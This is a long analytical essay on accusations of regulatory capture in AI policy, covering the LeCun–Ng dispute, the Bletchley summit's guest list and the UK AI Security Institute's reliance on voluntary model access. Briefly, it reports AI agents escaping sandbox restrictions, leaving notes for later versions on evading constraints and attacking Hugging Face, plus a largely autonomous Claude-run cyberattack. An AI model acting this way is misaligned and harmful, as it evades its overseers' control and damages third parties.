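They concluded that governments should not restrict AI research and development out of fear of extinction. LeCun did not oppose all regulation. In his 29 October post, he listed "product regulations" among the forces he trusted to keep AI beneficial.

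LeCun's evidence that fears of AI were exaggerated was mostly about how limited the technology was in 2023. He told the Financial Times that existing models could not plan or really reason, and that no system could learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager can. He said debating existential risk was premature until somebody had a design that could rival a cat's ability to learn. He compared rules for frontier models to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them.

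LeCun also expected machines to become more intelligent than people in most domains one day. He thought they would stay "under our control" because engineers could build moral character into them, much as societies make laws for people. The weakness of the models in 2023 supports his claim that superhuman AI was a long way off, but it is little evidence about whether people could control such AI. His claim about control depends on a design that nobody had yet built, and he made a similar objection against his opponents.

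A free model of similar quality would push down the price that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could charge for theirs, so they had a reason to want fewer open models. But Ng's phrase "large tech companies" is too broad. Meta was giving its Llama models away, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. More technology companies would probably have tried to frighten the public about extinction if that were an obvious way to make money.

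The industry was still divided in 2026. Techdirt quotes a report that technology executives, fearing restrictions on open models, privately worked out a case for them that year. Several of their companies made open models or sold hardware to businesses that used them.

Whether a rule hurts open models depends on the duty it imposes. According to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), Amodei told a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 that a company can watch how people use a model on its own servers and cut off access, but that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". Duties to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore fall hardest on open developers, while a duty to test a model before release would burden open and closed developers about equally.

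The rules governments had announced by then were mild. Biden's executive order of 30 October applied its reporting duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it took about 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Near the end of the Bletchley summit, Meta joined OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others in a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before release. Neither measure banned open models. LeCun and Ng were predicting what later laws would do, and they were right that lobbyists could push such laws toward a ban.

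LeCun feared that a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control the systems through which people get most of their information, which he saw as a danger to democracy and cultural diversity. Open-weight models reduce this danger because a university or a small company can adapt them without asking permission. They do less to lower the cost of training a large model, so a start-up that builds on Llama instead of relying on OpenAI still depends on Meta to keep publishing new versions.

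The last two premises do not depend on the first. Someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still think that a badly written rule would hand AI to a few companies, and many of the Mozilla signatories may have held that view. Someone who holds it has to weigh the loss of competition against the gain in safety. LeCun and Ng could treat the loss of competition as decisive only because they saw almost no gain in safety.

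### Truth, sincerity and advantage

The dispute mixed three questions that need different evidence: whether the risk is real, whether the people warning about it are sincere, and who would gain from the rules they want. Ng answered all three at once when he said that companies were creating fear to avoid competition. LeCun was more careful about sincerity. When Ng accused large companies of lying, LeCun responded, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used", and added that some of the executives were "genuinely worried" but wrong.

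A speaker's motive for making a claim weakens their word as evidence but does not make the claim false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an executive who profits from alarm would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the risk were real and 0.8 if it were not. A listener who thought the risk 50% likely to be real should move only to about 53% on hearing the warning. Suppose an independent scientist would warn with probability 0.6 if the risk were real but only 0.2 if it were not. That scientist's warning should move the same listener from 50% to 75%. A warning from an interested party is therefore a reason to look for other witnesses, not to believe the opposite. In 2023 the other witnesses disagreed. Hinton and Bengio were alarmed, and many of their peers were not.

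Altman's record gives some evidence about his sincerity. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to protect from competitors then. The post is weaker evidence about his 2023 testimony, because he could have kept using the warning after he stopped believing it.

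Sincerity doesn't rule out capture. An executive who believes that rivals are reckless has reason to ask for a rule that excludes them, and may press for it harder than a cynic would. LeCun's phrase "superiority complex" describes such a person. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this would be capture if the rule went against the public interest, whatever the executive believed. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so the case would be harder to make under their definition, but a critic could still make it without showing that the chief executive was lying, if others in the company wanted the rule for profit.

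Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the fear of extinction a "quasi-religious ideology" on X and said large technology companies were using it to promote their products and strengthen their position. In her account, as in Yandle's, the believers and the people who profit can be different. Press coverage put her on the same side as Ng, although she was making the distraction argument, which is a worry about too little regulation, and he was worried about too much.

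### What the scientists themselves stood to gain

Hinton gave up a senior job at Google, which is good evidence that he meant his warning, although he also said that the company had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). His resignation is strong evidence against the view that everyone warning of extinction is knowingly part of a plan, but it does little to answer LeCun, who had accused Hinton only of helping the lobbyists unintentionally.

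Bengio had no frontier company. His proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety would have sent a great deal of money to his own field, so he had some interest in it. But it would also have cost the frontier developers a lot, so it is hard to see as a favour to them.

LeCun's employer had more at stake than either. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that Meta might want its open models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google's Android did for phones. Meta could then earn money from additional services and benefit from the many developers who knew its system. A rule against open-weight models would have ruined this plan. The Decoder also defended LeCun, arguing that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer and that he may have started Meta's open strategy himself. People make the same defence of Hassabis and Amodei, who also chose companies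 that suited their beliefs.

Ng signed the Mozilla statement as head of AI Fund, which helps to build AI start-ups, and such companies benefit from cheap models that they can download. Hassabis, who denied wanting regulatory capture, had unusual access to the British government because the company he led was advising it closely in the weeks before the summit. Dismissing any one of LeCun's, Ng's and Hassabis's arguments because of a financial interest would also mean dismissing the other two.

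Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, has studied who makes accusations of capture. For *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), she asked interest groups that had taken part in making 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents whether they would call the process captured, and gave them all the same definition. Groups involved in the same rule still gave different answers. Those that had achieved less of what they wanted were more likely to say that industry had captured the process. Yackee concludes that groups may sometimes use the label strategically, to discredit a rule they dislike.

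Her result doesn't show that the losers were wrong. If an industry really had captured a rule, the groups on the other side would lose and would correctly complain of capture, which alone would produce a link between losing and complaining. When two groups apply the same definition to the same process and disagree, at least one has misjudged it, but that could as easily be a winner who sees nothing wrong. The study also deals with finished rules on food and medicines, while in October 2023 there was no AI rule over which anyone could have lost.

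There is good reason not to count accusations as evidence. LeCun, who made the charge, was chief scientist of a company that expected to lose from limits on open models, and Hassabis, who denied it, headed a company that might have gained from them.

### The charge against Anthropic

LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, in response to a report by Anthropic on a cyberattack. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to break into organisations. Common Dreams reported the company's claim that this was the first large-scale cyberattack on record to run "without substantial human intervention". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*, people stepped in only four to six times in each campaign, while Claude did most of the work of mapping networks, finding flaws and writing code to exploit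 them. The targets included technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

When the US senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." The Decoder reported in *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* that he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would shut out open models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had made a similar charge against Anthropic a month earlier, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

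Some security professionals also criticised the report because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. One consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Without such details, outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust, a case of information asymmetry. The omission is a fair reason to doubt the details, but it does not show that the attack never happened or that Anthropic published the report to get a law passed.

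The incident also does not fit LeCun's theory well, because the attackers used a closed model. It would most directly support stricter duties on companies like Anthropic. A defender of LeCun could answer that Anthropic noticed the attack only because it ran the model on its own servers, and that this is a useful argument against releasing models openly. Both readings are possible, and Murphy's call for regulation was too general to support either.

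LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a billion dollars in March 2026 to develop an alternative to large language models. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* notes, his criticism of those companies is not entirely selfless, because money that leaves them could go to his own approach.

LeCun has also described Amodei in ways that are hard to reconcile. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Amodei "deluded" in an interview with Fortune published on 1 October 2026. That implies Amodei believes what he says, which fits LeCun's concession in 2023 that some executives were sincere. But The Decoder reports that LeCun had also accused Amodei of intellectual dishonesty, and in another 2026 post LeCun claimed that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models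 would be made illegal", which suggests a deliberate plan. Amodei could be mistaken about some risks and calculating about others, but LeCun has not said which.

Amodei replied in a July 2026 statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The qualification about dangerous capabilities matters because a rule could forbid the release of the most capable open models while leaving open models legal in general. Amodei has directly denied that Anthropic wanted every open model banned, if that is LeCun's charge, but his denial does not address whether Anthropic favours rules that its open competitors would find harder to meet.

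In June 2026, the American government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Techdirt reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. LeCun had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to restrict its rivals, but these controls restricted Anthropic. Anthropic may still have hoped to gain from regulation, since a strategy can fail, but the episode shows that a company cannot count on directing the government's alarm at others.

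At a trade fair in Paris, LeCun compared the measure to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He was defending the products of a company he had attacked for years, which suggests he holds the principle sincerely and doesn't just use it against competitors.

### Later evidence on cyberattacks

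The premise that the companies exaggerate the risk looked weaker in 2026 than in 2023, at least for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software's makers do not yet know about. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) took the claim seriously and predicted that other companies' models would soon be able to do the same. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with a limited group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software first.

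LeCun dismissed the reaction on 9 April as "BS from self-delusion". NewsX's *‘Mythos Drama’* (2026) also reports that Gary Marcus thought the model was overhyped, while the security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike said such tools could reduce months of work to minutes. The two companies were not neutral either, because they were working with the model and sell protection against the attacks it might make possible.

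LeCun was responding to a post from Aisle, an AI security company, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could largely reproduce the analysis Anthropic had presented, according to *Yann Le Cun, ancien directeur scientifique en IA chez Meta* (2026). If Aisle was right, Anthropic had overstated how special its model was. But the danger would also be more widespread than Anthropic had suggested, because many more people could obtain the ability to find such flaws.

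Most of this evidence came from Anthropic or from companies selling security. The events of July 2026 are harder to dismiss as marketing. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, began escaping its restrictions on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, on 11 July. Platformer also quotes a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints, though Reuters could not establish a connection with the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, attributed it to a swarm of the company's agents. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A company trying to profit from fear would be unlikely to advertise itself with a real attack on another business, especially one it had failed to notice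 in time.

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments in which developers test AI systems. Leaks may well explain how the agents got out, but not what they did next, and better sandboxes would not stop a person who deliberately uses a capable model to attack someone. In 2023 LeCun had said that AI models could not plan or really reason. Whether or not these agents did either, they carried out enough steps in the right order to break into a company.

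None of this shows that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun can consistently accept that a cyberattack succeeded while having "zero concerns" about extinction. But the evidence is a reason to consider the two risks separately, which he did not do when he told Murphy that people were playing him. AI-assisted cyberattacks have now happened, so critics of a rule against them have to show that the rule itself is badly designed.

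The evidence on open-weight models is mixed. If models that anyone can download can find serious flaws in software, nobody can withdraw them, as Amodei said in 2023. But defenders can download them too, and restricting new releases would not affect the copies attackers already have.

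## Who was invited to Bletchley, and who objected

The scientists argued largely about motives, which outsiders can rarely check. Other critics objected to the guest list for the Bletchley summit, which is easier to verify. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter calling it "a missed opportunity".

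Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Privacy International and several international union federations among the signatories. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also names some former insiders, including Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council.

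In the text published by the TUC, the signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They called it a "closed door event", preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They were concerned about harms that were already happening: employers were firing people by algorithm, lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode, and police forces were using discredited software to predict crime. They asked for people exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed, but did not ask for any particular law.

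The letter's signatories accused companies of *seeking* to shape the rules. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group went further in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* and claimed that they had succeeded, saying the government was letting businesses that profit from AI "set the UK's agenda".

Executives of medium-sized technology companies also complained that only companies with the largest models could get an invitation, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Their complaint fits the entry-barrier version of the charge, while the unions' complaint fits the corrosive version because the unions wanted more regulation of products already in use.

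### The guest list

The UK Government published its list of confirmed attendees on 31 October, the day after the letter. It grouped 120 organisations, not including itself, under four headings that it did not define.

| Heading | Organisations | Day one | Day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Roundtables | A few, in the prime minister's session with companies |
| Governments | 27 | Roundtables | All in the ministers' sessions; a smaller group with the prime minister |
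| Industry and related organisations | 40 | Roundtables | Ten companies, in the prime minister's session |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | Roundtables | Some, including the European Union |

No trade union appears under any heading, although techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, does.

"Academia and civil society" was the largest category, but 17 of its 46 entries were universities or parts of them. Oxford appeared three times and Stanford twice. Roughly eight more were research bodies such as the Royal Society, and two were public agencies. The other 19 or so were think tanks, campaign groups, funders and similar organisations, which had little in common. They included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, Open Philanthropy, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies.

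The organisations listed under industry were also varied. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that 34 of the 40 were technology companies and that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. The others included trade bodies such as techUK. The UK Government list also includes the chip designer Graphcore and the security consultancy Trail of Bits, so the executives who told Axios that only builders of the largest models could come were not quite right. Hugging Face and Mistral, which depend on open-weight models, attended alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 40 industry guests did not necessarily want the same thing.

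### Who could join which session

On 1 November the guests split into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do. The press could not attend. Officials described the discussions as "multi-disciplinary" in the UK government's programme. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of the chairs' summaries, four of the chairs came from governments and four from research institutes, universities or non-profits, so none was a company employee.

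Access narrowed on the second day. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit for Sunak, explained the day's format to MPs on 8 November, in evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Ministers from all 28 countries could meet under the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, with no companies or campaigners present. Sunak chaired a separate track for "like-minded countries", which included the talks with companies about testing their models. Clifford said these countries shared security ties and had jurisdiction over the companies. His account explains China's absence from the testing talks, but not why so few campaigners were there.

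The testing session produced the summit's only joint agreement between governments and companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, but no civil society organisation. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) confirms that some civil society representatives attended, and Axios put their number at three. On day one, companies and the "academia and civil society" group were roughly equal in number, but in this session there were about three companies for each civil society representative.

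### The government's defence

Ministers justified the guest list mainly by citing the summit's subject. Baroness O'Grady, a former head of the TUC, asked whether the government planned to invite a TUC representative. Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, replied on 26 October that the summit "is not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), a record of written questions. He thanked the unions for their earlier contributions but did not say whether the TUC would be invited.

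This defence is partly reasonable, because a union has no special expertise on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But the government chose catastrophic risk as the theme, so the defence only shifts the dispute from the guest list to that choice. The summit also covered more than Camrose implied. Clifford told MPs that the organisers "very much" saw bias and discrimination as questions of safety, and a union could have contributed to one of the eight roundtables, which covered bias, crime, elections and inequality.

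The government also argued that places were limited and that it had consulted widely beforehand. Officials counted 24 events, some held with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and other bodies, and said hundreds of people had taken part. Tech Monitor described a series of these talks as a response to worries that large technology companies would shape the agenda. Donelan also held a roundtable with civil society groups.

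The government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September and, by its own account, invited wider views after that, so those consulted could not choose the subject. They may still have affected the sessions, since the British Academy held its private roundtable on 12 October, four days before the programme came out. Developers had a more direct channel. According to the UK Government's introduction to the summit, Clifford and his colleague Jonathan Black began talks in early September with other countries and "a number of leading frontier AI organisations".

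Officials did publish some unwelcome opinions from the events. At least one participant warned that complex rules and compliance costs would favour "tech giants" over start-ups and could make Britain "a place of regulatory capture". Officials did not attribute any of the comments, so readers cannot tell whether this one came from a union, a start-up or an investor.

After the summit, an MP asked for the invitation list and the attendance list, but the UK Government pointed only to the attendance list. This makes it hard to know how selective the government was, because an organisation missing from that list may have turned down an invitation.

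### The critics who attended

Several critics both signed the open letter and attended the summit, including Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. In a joint statement published by AI Now, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, seven organisations and five individual researchers at the summit complained that the government had invited "only a small subset" of civil society.

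Their demands were more concrete than the letter's. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing throughout a system's life, make companies legally liable for harm and give regulators the power to impose sanctions. They rejected voluntary measures and said companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Axios reported that Sunak used the same image at the end of the summit to argue for government testing, but the tests he announced were voluntary.

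Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, was one of the few campaigners who also attended the second day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she described herself as "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" and told the leaders and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". She welcomed independent testing before release but called the companies' agreement to it "fragile" until legislators made it law.

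The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, also signed the joint statement, but its *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* praised the summit for "bringing together a wide range of countries and stakeholders". The summit was about the think tank's own subject. Yackee similarly found that interest groups judge the same process differently depending on how much they got from it, which is a reason for caution about both the praise and the complaints.

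After the first day's roundtables, the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told reporters that the companies' safety policies "sound very nice" but were not good enough, and that the discussions had "made me believe we need to regulate as fast as we can", according to Computer Weekly. She also wanted unions and workers at future summits. She was only one minister, and the European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, but her reaction shows that meeting executives does not always persuade officials of the industry's view.

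### What an attendance list can prove

The list shows that many companies had a way to influence governments that unions did not have. It cannot show that the companies changed any text, or that the result was worse for the public.

Companies are unlikely to have influenced the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main text, at the event itself. Governments agreed it on 1 November, the same day as the roundtables, so diplomats must have settled most of the wording beforehand. If companies shaped it, they probably did so in the preceding weeks, in meetings that the attendance list does not cover. For the same reason, a seat for the TUC would probably not have changed the Declaration, although it might have changed what the chairs reported.

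The chairs' summaries are hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies controlled the discussion, although nothing in them was binding. The roundtable on developers concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". The scientists' roundtable wanted the burden of proof on safety to stay with the companies selling AI. In the chair's summary of the whole summit, the UK government wrote that several participants wanted to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course".

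The ten companies' influence over the testing agreement is much easier to establish, because they were parties to it and it depended on their consent. Whether the agreement harmed the public depends on what governments would have done otherwise, and Britain had no testing law ready to put in its place.

### The letter and the Declaration compared

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) includes many of the letter's concerns, usually in more general terms.

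| Concern in the letter | Nearest wording in the Declaration |
|---|---|
| Dismissal by algorithm | Employment, as one of the areas of daily life where AI poses risks; nothing on dismissal, workers or unions |
| Unfair loan decisions | Fairness and "bias mitigation"; nothing on lending |
| Biometric surveillance and predictive policing | Human rights, privacy and data protection; neither practice by name |
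| A few large companies gaining power over small businesses and artists | Nothing |
| An equal seat for the people most affected | A promise to involve "a broad range of partners as appropriate" |

The governments called the problems of fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". The letter is very unlikely to have caused this, since it appeared only two days earlier. But the governments mostly left these problems to existing international bodies. Their own programme of work was to build a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks and to develop national policies in response. Both parts dealt with frontier AI, so the programme included no new work on the everyday harms that concerned the letter's signatories.

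Governments, as well as companies, benefited from these gaps. Damini Satija of Amnesty International said the agenda "clearly favours interests of the tech industry", but her main examples were government systems, including a Dutch one that had wrongly flagged families for benefit fraud. Police forces and welfare departments use many of the tools that the signatories objected to. Governments therefore had reasons to leave biometric surveillance and predictive policing out of the text even without any lobbying.

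The omission of market power suits the largest developers better than any other omission. Governments were aware of the issue. Kak pointed out that President Biden, in an executive order signed that week, had told the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules for fair competition in AI, and that Britain's competition regulator had already reported on language models. But a text that 28 countries and the European Union all had to accept was likely to be vaguer than an American order. When MPs asked Clifford which points had been hardest to agree, he declined to describe the negotiations but named open-source models as an unresolved question.

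## How governments came to depend on the companies for access and expertise

Ten companies joined the testing agreement on the second day at Bletchley, but Britain had no law that could make any of them hand over a model afterwards, so it had to ask. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes these requests. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its release. AISI is not a regulator, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that it cannot approve or ban a model.

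### What the developer controls

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, and AISI regularly does. But only the developer can provide a model before release, when a bad result might still change or delay the launch. Unless the developer has published the model's parameters, it is also the only source of a version without the safeguards that make the public model refuse dangerous requests. Testers want that version because they need to know what the model can do, and they learn little about that from a refusal.

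A developer that volunteers access therefore controls its timing. If testers get the model three days before launch, they can run only short experiments. The developer also controls the depth of access, since it can offer an ordinary chat window or a version with the safeguards removed. It has a say over what testers publish too, because an unreleased product is a commercial secret and the developer can make confidentiality a condition of access.

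The tester will also need access to the company's next model. If the tester publishes findings that embarrass the company, the company may give that access late or not at all, and the tester knows this even if nobody makes a threat. A company's financial auditor is in a similar position, except that the law requires large companies to have an auditor.

The developer also has reasons to cooperate. AISI shares what it finds, so the company has skilled attackers test its product before criminals do. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, which simulates attacks, said in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, "They actually strengthen their system with us." Refusing can also damage a company's reputation, but only if people hear about it.

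If this account is right, we would expect developers to withhold access when it becomes inconvenient for them, and AISI to be gentle with them in public. The record supports the first prediction better than the second.

### One promise in several wordings

In June 2023 Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Early access would let officials see a model before the public did, but a company could provide priority access just by giving them a generous usage allowance on a product already on sale.

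On 2 November, at the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement". He said like-minded governments and AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The government's press release was vaguer, saying that both sides had "a crucial role to play" in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. In the published statement from the session, no company committed to submitting its future models to the British institute.

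The companies probably did agree to something when they met Sunak. He described the agreement in public that day, and when journalists later asked about missing tests, the companies did not deny having promised them. But the lack of a denial is weak evidence, because a company still negotiating with the British government had little reason to contradict the prime minister. The companies let people believe they had promised to hand over their models, but they never put that promise in writing, so they did not break a written commitment. An unwritten promise suited both sides, because it gave Sunak a result to announce and placed no obligation on the companies.

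In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies were pressing the government to explain which tests it was running, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The questions were reasonable, since delaying a launch is expensive. A regulator would have answered them in its rules, but AISI had to settle them with each developer.

Two months later Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without first giving the institute access. Anthropic had released models in March and had not yet allowed pre-release tests either. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and formerly Britain's deputy prime minister, objected to "jumping through hoops in each and every single different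 jurisdiction". He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

The AI Security Institute had at least some access to companies' models. In the *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. He did not name the model or its developer.

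The House of Commons science committee took a harder line that month. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment tests. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley, and to report the developer's reasons. Officials and politicians were by then describing the same agreement quite differently:

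| Date | Source | Wording | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sunak | "early or priority access" | Access before the public, or ahead of other users |
| 2 November 2023 | Sunak | "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" | Some joint testing before release |
| 2 November 2023 | Government press release | "collaborating on testing the next generation of AI models" | Some joint testing, before and after release |
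| May 2024 | Hogarth, for the institute | companies "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations" | Some joint testing, at no particular time |
| May 2024 | Greg Clark, the committee's chair | "developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute" | Every new model |

Only Clark's version is specific enough for a company to break. The committee's proposal to name companies would have put pressure on them not to refuse, without requiring a new law, but later ministers chose to say less about access.

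### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the official silence

Cooperation improved after the MPs' report. In November and December 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Both models were already on the market when the results came out, so customers could not have used the results to decide whether to wait. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the British institute counted evaluations of 16 models and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. The count does not measure early access, because the institute also tests models that are already public.

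By April 2026 AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The agreements made the relationship more regular, but no British law required developers to sign them.

Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much discretion companies still had over government access to their models. The company released the model on 25 March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing, and did not at first answer a journalist who asked whether it had shared the model with governments. It later told TIME that it had given the model to several outside firms and to AISI, but to AISI only after the release.

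In a letter on 29 August, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its international safety pledges, which included the voluntary commitments from the Seoul summit. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter, but the signatories included people with other concerns, such as the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron.

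A company in London gave AISI, a British government body, access to its model only after releasing it to the public. No evidence has emerged that this caused any harm, but the public lost the chance of a check before release, and that loss is hard to measure. The public did not learn even the timing of AISI's access until five months later.

The company then gave AISI access to a later model, Gemini 3, before release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

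Some secrecy is reasonable, since revealing that AISI has a model may reveal that a launch is near. That reason no longer applies once the model is on sale, and the question was about models the public could already use. A government that never says which companies refused gives up the main penalty available to it. It also avoids admitting how often the voluntary system failed.

### Mythos 5.1 and the American government

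Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and restricted it to approved partners. A week later the Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is wrong if Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro is true. Withholding the model was still a sharp change for Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that in April the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to test the original Mythos model.

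This refusal was more serious than Google's because the launch was restricted. AISI could examine Gemini 2.5 Pro once it was on sale, but it could not buy access to Mythos 5.1.

The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Privately, officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but stressed the institute's "trusted relationships".

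A tester that depends on a company would be expected to talk this way. But the government may also have suspected that the decision was not really Anthropic's. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In its account of the Politico story, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* said the companies had to choose between disappointing AISI and displeasing the White House.

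Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that the request was the reason, but when it launched the model it said it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. It had also learned in June that it could not defy the government's wishes, when export controls forced it to shut off two models.

If the White House was responsible, the decisive influence came from a foreign government rather than the industry, so this was not regulatory capture. But it does show that Britain depends on more than the companies' goodwill. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". In his view, the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, argued instead that an institute relying on volunteers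 "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

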